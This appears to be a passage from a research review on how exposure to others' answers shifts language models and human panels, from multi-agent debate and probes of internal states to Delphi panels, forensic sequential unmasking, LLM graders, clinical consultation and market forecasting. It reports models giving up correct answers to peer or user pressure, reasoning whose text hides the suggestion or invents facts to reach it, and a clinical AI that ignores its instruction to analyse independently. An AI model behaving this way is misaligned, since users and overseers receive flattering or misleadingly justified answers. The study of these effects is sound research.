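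Their probe at the last layer picked the right option only 18.8% of the time under this pressure, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Kumarappan and Mujoo take the low score to mean that the peers' answer had replaced the right one in the model's state, not just blurred it. The score can't establish this, because the probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give rather than the right answer. The two were the same on the questions used to train it. Such a probe would report the peers' option whenever the model was about to choose it, even if the state still contained the right answer.

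Ni and Zou ran into this problem in an early study. A coordinator told agents which letter to report regardless of their own view, so the researchers knew that the reported letter differed from the agent's own. In 1,000 cases, their readout never ranked the agent's own letter first.

They therefore looked for a premise that nobody had stated, such as Spain in the Sagrada Família question. Each agent answered alone, and three scripted peers then gave a wrong answer. Just as the agent began its second answer, they read its state using the *Jacobian lens*, a version of the logit lens that accounts for what the remaining layers usually do to a state. They counted how often the premise ranked among the 100 most prominent words and subtracted the same count for an unrelated place.

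The table gives results for the three versions of the experiment, with the agent's first answer visible, hidden or never given. All three used only questions the agent had answered correctly alone.

| Model | Gave in: visible / hidden / no first answer | Premise reading in agents that gave in (points): visible / hidden / no first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% / 89% / 62% | 85 / 43 / 50 |
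| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% / 73% / 77% | 22 / 29 / 28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% / 36% / 43% | 24 / 37 / 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% / 71% / 60% | 3 / 25 / 39 |

With their first answer in view, agents of three models still represented the premise after giving in, and Llama's barely did. The plain logit lens found almost nothing in the same layers, at most 6 points. (Little of this comes from capital cities. On those questions, agents of three of the models never gave in.)

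The premise also appeared in agents that had given no earlier answer, so it may not be a trace of the private answer. The model can work out the premise again from the question, which is still in its context. Some of the material for a right answer survives, but not the answer itself.

The first column of results is a rough but direct test of answering before exposure. Three of the models gave in much less often when they had answered first and could see that answer. Llama gave in more often, but it was also tested with a different prompt format. The prompts with and without a first answer differed slightly in wording. The peers were always wrong, so the results don't measure how receptive the models are to correct answers.

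### What a readout cannot show

A model can represent Spain without believing anything about the answer or using Spain to choose one. Ni and Zou tested whether models used the premise by adding its pattern to the internal state of agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, which they chose after seeing the results, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Adding the pattern for an unrelated place restored it in 8% and 9%. Adding the premise's pattern had no effect in Llama or Gemma, although the premise was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen.

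A low reading is just as hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer whatever they believed, the premise reading fell to 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B and to 4 or less in the other models. An agent told what to say doesn't need to work out the answer, so a missing premise doesn't mean it has changed its mind.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports a wider gap between what models can work out and what they use. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models proposed solutions to logic puzzles. In one run, each model only had to judge whether a solution met all the conditions. In another, it had to solve the puzzle with the same solution supplied as evidence. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid solutions they had rejected as judges.

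Researchers could decode the result of the check from Llama's internal state, but strengthening or weakening that signal barely changed its decision, whereas the equivalent change did affect Gemma's decisions. Kawada and Kellis also found that when they altered the model's answer by intervening on its internal state, its stated verdict on the solution could change to match. A verdict given after a model has answered is therefore poor evidence of what it had worked out beforehand. In the experiments on disputes, the model knowingly overrode a blinded copy's verdict, which may be another case of a model not following a sound judgement available to it.

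Having a model write down its private answer takes less work than reading the answer from inside the model later, and requires no decoding. Ni and Zou tried something like the latter in unscripted debates by counting the answers that agents represented most strongly instead of the ones they stated. After the first exchange, the stated votes were at least as accurate in all four models (for Qwen3.5-4B, 76% against 71% for the internal answers). Shapira and colleagues also found that probes for sycophancy became less reliable when the user applied pressure in ways that the training examples had not included.

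### Reasoning that bends

In most of these experiments, the models had to answer immediately. Models that write out their reasoning have more opportunity to recover from a wrong suggestion, and Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that most do. In their tests, the suggestion was in the prompt from the start and came either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". The table shows the share of originally correct answers that each model dropped for the suggested wrong one.

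| Model | User: answer only | User: with reasoning | Professor: answer only | Professor: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Claude followed suggestions more often when it reasoned. In the other models, reasoning reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it, and the remaining sycophancy was harder to see. The length, vocabulary and sentence structure of the reasoning hardly changed when the prompt contained a suggestion. Even when reasoning led a model away from the suggested answer, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion.

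On questions with a right answer, reasoning that ended in the suggested answer was most often inconsistent. The text supported another option, or none, and then jumped to the suggested one. A reader can catch that by comparing the steps with the conclusion. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On questions of opinion, it tended to list only the points in favour. In these cases the conclusion follows from the text, and a reader with nothing else to compare it with may see no problem.

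To find out when the models gave way to the suggestion, Feng and colleagues divided the reasoning of three open models into ten parts and read the internal state at each. The models already leaned towards the suggestion before they wrote anything, though less when the prompt asked for reasoning. The lean then grew, shrank or reversed during the reasoning. Some of this movement is guaranteed because the researchers grouped the cases by final answer, but the starting lean clearly didn't determine the final answer in every case.

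*Sycophantic Anchors* found that in a reasoning model based on Llama, the sentences that committed it to the user's wrong answer clustered 5% to 15% of the way through the text. One user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the answer to a question about the edges of tectonic plates. The model reasoned correctly until its fifth sentence, which cited the village as a reason to agree. Sentences with this much influence appeared in 87% of the responses that ended in the user's answer, but in only 13% of the correct responses.

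The paper argues that the prompt doesn't settle the outcome in advance. Across four models, a probe could tell yielding from sound reasoning 55% to 68% of the time at the end of the prompt, where chance is 50%, and 73% to 78% of the time at the committing sentence. But 68% is well above chance, and Feng's models leaned towards the suggestion from the start. The two results fit together if the opinion enters the model's state at once and the reasoning then decides how much it counts. (In one of the four models, a classifier that saw only the words did better than the probe, so the internal readings added little there.)

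The evidence favours the view that others' opinions change the model's answer as it forms, rather than overriding a finished answer at the end. When models answer at once, the opinion affects what they retrieve before a right answer has formed. When they reason first, many go wrong within the first few sentences and build on the mistake. The best evidence that the private answer survives is Ni and Zou's premise, but the model may be working it out afresh, and only the two Qwen models could be shown to use it. All the internal measurements come from open models, most of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters. None followed a model that had written out its full reasoning before seeing others' views, so a complete private derivation might hold up better than an answer letter alone did.

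For a designer, this makes when a model reasons more important than how long it reasons. Asking for more steps after it has seen others' views helps many models, but those steps may already lean towards the view they are supposed to test. Reasoning written beforehand can't have been influenced by seeing that view. If the program saves it, anyone can compare it with the later reasoning, find the step where the two diverge, and look there for a good argument or an invented fact.

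## Procedures already in use, from Delphi panels to AI forecasting

Long before language models existed, expert panels and crime laboratories were saving first judgements so that anyone could compare them with later ones. The best-known procedure is the *Delphi method*. Researchers at the RAND Corporation devised it in the early 1950s, when the Californian institute worked largely for the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

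Their seven panelists, including four economists and an electronics engineer, estimated how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the experts' first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several more questionnaires, the range narrowed to 167–360.

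### How a Delphi panel works

Details vary, but a typical panel goes through four steps:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone.
2. An organiser summarises the answers without names, usually as the median and the range that contains the middle half.
3. The experts read the summary and answer again, still alone. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes, those outside the middle half must defend their answers or reconsider them.
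4. The organiser repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers settle, then takes the median or mean of the last round.

Experts on a Delphi panel first answer in private, then revise in private after seeing what the others think. They have no step for revising their answers before they see the others' views. Anonymity protects them from a domineering colleague or a loss of face by hiding who holds each view, but they still see the views themselves.

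Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the procedure on students, mostly from UCLA, with questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. After the students saw a summary of the first round, the panel's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51, and was as accurate as before on the other 80.

Agreement alone can't produce that gain, because if every student moved to the median, the median would stay where it was. It improved partly because the students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed, which is when Tian and colleagues' theory predicts a benefit. Also, of two students equally far from the median, the one further from the truth tended to move more. But distance from the median affected students' revisions much more than distance from the truth did. The answers converged more than their accuracy justified,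 and when the first median was already very close to the truth, the second was on average worse.

### What drives the gain

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the studies that compared Delphi panels with other ways of using a group. Delphi beat a plain average of private answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five, lost in one and tied in two. But only five of the 12 studies favouring Delphi over a plain average found a significant gain. In the other seven, the gain was small, inconsistent or limited to certain conditions. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), an earlier review with the same tallies, found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. RAND itself published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

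Many comparisons between Delphi and a plain average compare a panel's last round with its first. By the last round, the experts have seen other people's answers and also had more time to think. Two studies from the 1980s separated these effects by asking control groups to estimate again without feedback. The control groups did at least as well as the Delphi panels. Hao and colleagues found much the same for the majority vote when copies of GPT-4o reconsidered alone. Some of the improvement attributed to sharing views in Delphi may therefore come from reconsidering.

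The kind of feedback also matters. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists averages, some only the others' reasons, and some no feedback. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes were the most likely to be improvements, and their accuracy rose most. Dalkey had found no benefit from sharing reasons, but he collected them only from students with outlying answers, and students guessing the number of telephones in Africa may not have had useful reasons to give. Rowe and Wright recommend sharing everyone's reasons along with the average, because people who agree on a number may have different reasons for it.

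None of this tests whether experts should answer before they see others' views, because every Delphi panellist does so. Comparing Delphi with ordinary meetings doesn't isolate the effect of answering first either, because Delphi also removes names and conversation and replaces the group's consensus with an average.

### Talking between two private estimates

In *estimate-talk-estimate*, panellists write down an answer, discuss it aloud and then answer again alone. Among the studies that Rowe and Wright collected, two found this method more accurate than Delphi, one found it less accurate and three found no notable difference. Conversation might convey reasons better than a questionnaire does, but Rowe and Wright suspect that it also lets the most talkative members regain their influence.

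The *IDEA protocol* is a modern relative of the Delphi panel, and its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tried it on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find. Each participant privately gave a lowest, highest and best estimate, and said how confident they were that the truth lay between the lowest and highest. The researchers then showed each of eight groups its members' anonymous estimates. The groups exchanged comments by email for ten days, and then everyone could privately revise. Of the 76 people who began, 58 finished, and 13 of the 14 questions could eventually be scored.

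In the table, an error of 0 is perfect and 0.31 is the worst possible on any one question.

| | Round 1, private | Round 2, after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Typical individual's error | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Typical group average's error | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| How often the groups' 80% ranges contained the truth | 69% | 77% |

Averaging the private estimates accounted for 0.011 of the 0.015 total improvement, and discussion accounted for the rest. Discussion helped individuals more clearly than groups. Individuals who revised a best estimate typically made it more accurate 67% of the time, while the groups' averages improved 52% of the time. Pooling all 58 people's estimates did no better than pooling those of a typical group of five to nine, as one would expect if their errors were correlated.

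Some of the largest corrections came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had forecast 60 starfish per two-minute tow, apparently after mixing up two measures, and changed it to 0.6 during the discussion. The survey found 0.14. A private recheck might have caught that slip, but Hemming and colleagues had no group that revised alone. They also had no group that discussed first, so they did not test the order of the steps, which they adopted from earlier work.

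### Recording the evidence before seeing the suspect's sample

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the examiners had partly worked backwards from Mayfield's prints, finding details in the blurred print from Madrid that weren't there. Seeing a suspect's fingerprint can influence how an examiner reads a blurred print, much as seeing a peer's answer can influence how someone reads a hard question.

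*Sequential unmasking* is meant to prevent this. Krane and colleagues proposed it for DNA analysis in 2008, and Dror and colleagues extended it to other comparisons in 2015. Before seeing the suspect's sample, the examiner studies the material from the crime scene and records its features and how clear they are. The examiner can make only limited changes to this record later, and must log them and keep the original on file. A colleague withholds information that is irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.

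Sequential unmasking is stricter than Delphi, which keeps first answers mainly to summarise them. It also makes every later departure from the first judgement visible. In a 2015 study by Ulery and colleagues, 170 fingerprint examiners marked the features of a crime-scene print before and after seeing a possible match. In 90% of the cases where they declared a match, they had added or removed features after seeing the second print. In the one false match the study recorded, the examiner had added almost all the matching features at that stage. Many such changes are legitimate, because a clear print can help an expert read a blurred one. A reviewer can't tell from the log which changes are legitimate, but can use it to find the ones to check.

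The best-known evidence of bias in DNA work concerns background information more than the order of examination. In 2011 Dror and Hampikian gave 17 analysts the DNA mixture from a real rape case without any details of the case. The original analysts, who knew that another defendant had accused the suspect, had concluded that he could not be excluded. Of the 17, one agreed, twelve excluded him, and four found the evidence inconclusive. This result supports withholding the accusation, but it doesn't measure how many errors an examiner avoids by documenting the evidence first.

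### Models as panellists and as graders

Ordinary multi-agent debate resembles a Delphi panel whose members share their reasons. Kaesberg and colleagues' Collective Improvement is even closer to Delphi, because its agents never discuss their drafts. Bertolotti and Mari (2025) copied Delphi more literally in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, using language models as the experts. Their panel discussed influences such as regulation and geopolitical tension, so its output can't be scored for accuracy the way Dalkey's can.

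Private answers are more clearly useful when one model grades another's work, which is now common practice among developers. A grader that reads a plausible but wrong solution may accept it. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested a remedy on ten mathematics questions, with GPT-4 making 20 judgements under each of three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgements. It failed in 6 when told to solve the problem first, with the answers already in view, and in 3 when it solved the problem in a separate run and then received its own solution as a reference.

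This is one of the few direct comparisons between reasoning in private and reasoning in view of someone else's answer. Zheng and colleagues noticed that a grader that could see the answers often repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch. But the difference between 6 and 3 out of 20 could easily be chance, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

Later graders often skip the separate run. The models in *J1* (Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) learned through training to write their own reference answer and compare the candidates with it, but the candidates are in the context from the start. On Kawada and Kellis's logic puzzles, models adopted solutions they had rejected as judges, which is another reason to keep solving and judging separate.

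A wrong private solution can also mislead a grader, so solving a problem first protects the grader from a wrong answer only if the grader can solve it. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that graders agreed with human experts much less on questions the graders couldn't answer. A small Qwen model given human-written reference answers was a better grader than GPT-4o given model-written ones.

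### A first or second opinion for clinicians

When a doctor consults an AI, each can influence the other. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two orders of consultation with 70 American physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one order. In the first, the physician read the AI's analysis before answering. In the second, the physician answered first, pasted that answer and the case into the AI, read its response and could then revise. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, and in both orders it could also compare its analysis with the physician's.

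Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, up from 75% before they consulted it. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the orders could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

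So answering privately first did not help these physicians, and it may have hurt them. One explanation is that they gave the AI's advice too little weight relative to their own answers, the egocentric discounting seen in the advice experiments. Another is that the AI gave worse advice when the physician answered first, because that answer was in its context.

The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input, but it often didn't. Everett and colleagues compared physicians' first answers with 29 analyses the AI wrote after seeing those answers and 29 it wrote without seeing them. The AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers made this comparison only after noticing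 the pattern, and it covers two of the cases, but the 45-point gap in diagnoses is hard to attribute to chance. The comparison doesn't show that the AI's list became less accurate.

Both explanations remain possible because in every arm of the trial, either the physician or the AI answered privately, but never both. A hospital could keep both answers private by having the program send the case to a blinded copy of the AI while the physician is still working, and show neither answer until both exist.

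Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect on the AI more directly. They gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 configurations of eight models. Each model listed possible diagnoses without notes, with an expert's notes, and with notes from a simulated clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. On average, the expert's notes raised the share of lists containing the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points. The misleading notes lowered GPT-4o's share by 29.8 points but barely lowered Gemini 3 Pro's. The expert's notes always contained the right diagnosis, so part of the gain is copying.

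The researchers then had a clinician dispute each model's diagnosis, arguing for the correct one when the model was wrong and for a plausible alternative when it was right.

| Model | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

Reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, much like the instructions on Hussain and Nielbo's frontier. But it reduced changes away from right answers proportionally more than changes away from wrong ones. By the break-even rule, arguments from a clinician who always takes the other side improve GPT-5's accuracy if it starts below about 65% without reasoning, or below about 80% with it.

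For models that yield easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's diagnoses before the clinician enters any view. They infer this from their results and did not test it as a procedure. They did test starting the clinician's notes with a warning such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". With the warning, GPT-5 without reasoning regained the 10 points it had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. This is an easy protection for clinicians who know when to be unsure, but a clinician who is confidently wrong wouldn't add the warning. Using a blinded copy of the AI doesn't depend on the clinician recognizing that doubt is warranted.

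### Forecasts before and after the market price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. An AI forecaster can make its own estimate and let a program combine it with the price, or it can see the price before estimating. Researchers usually judge the resulting forecast by its *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

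*AIA Forecaster* (2025) illustrates how much a separate forecast can add to a market price. On heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the AI, but the best combination of the two still gave the AI about a third of the weight. On questions not used to set the weights, that combination was more accurate than either the AI or the price alone.

Suppose the price implies a 60% chance that a bill will pass, and the AI forecasts 30% without seeing the price. With a third of the weight on the AI, the blend is 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 30% = 50%. The last column of the table shows the average score if half of all bills with these two forecasts pass.

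| | Forecast | Score if the bill passes | Score if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| AI alone | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Blend | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The blend is best when between 40% and 55% of such bills pass. If more pass, the price alone does better, and if fewer pass, the AI alone does better.

Now suppose the AI sees the price first and moves from 30% to 50% by itself. A program that doesn't account for this will blend the forecast with the price again and get 57%. The price has then been counted twice, so the AI's own evidence makes up only a ninth of the result. The loss in accuracy on such bills is small, but nobody can correct the weights later because there is no record that the AI would have said 30%.

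Something similar may explain a second result in *AIA Forecaster*. On another set of market questions, the system could see the price while it worked and scored 0.075, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. Blending in the price afterwards made the forecasts slightly worse, presumably because the system had already used it. However, an earlier system that was shown the price did worse than if it had just copied the price.

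The weight given to a private forecast should depend on its accuracy. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models that relied only on their training data had Brier scores (lower is better) 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's at the date when that data ended. Averaging the models' forecasts didn't help much, as the average still scored about twice as high as the market. A weak forecaster can still contribute if its mistakes differ from the crowd's. *TimeSeek* (2026) found only a low to moderate correlation (0.19 to 0.41) between the size of the models' errors and the size of the market's. The models also did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, which suggests giving them more weight there and very little when the price is close to 0% or 100%.

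Some systems use the market price as a starting point. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lets researchers choose whether the model sees the price, and describes the price as the most powerful single input for market questions. This compares seeing the price with never seeing it, so it doesn't show whether the timing matters. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studies bets on the words company executives will use in calls with investors, tells the model to treat the price as a baseline to evaluate. This produced better-calibrated forecasts, mainly where the market was unsure. Mixing those forecasts with the price improved them again, so counting the price twice is evidently not always harmful.

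*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) provides a more direct comparison. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, saw the median forecast of a human crowd, and then revised their own. Revising improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but a simple average of the models' private forecasts and the human median was more accurate still. Newer models may be better at combining a crowd's view with their own.

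Keeping a forecast private takes care when the AI can search the web. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a search can turn up the prediction market's page, and that a system that copies the price from it will look as good as the crowd. The paper proposes giving systems the price and scoring only how much they improve on it. This shows whether the final forecast adds anything, but not what the AI would have said without the crowd. To find that out, a designer still has to block those pages and save the AI's forecast before revealing the price.
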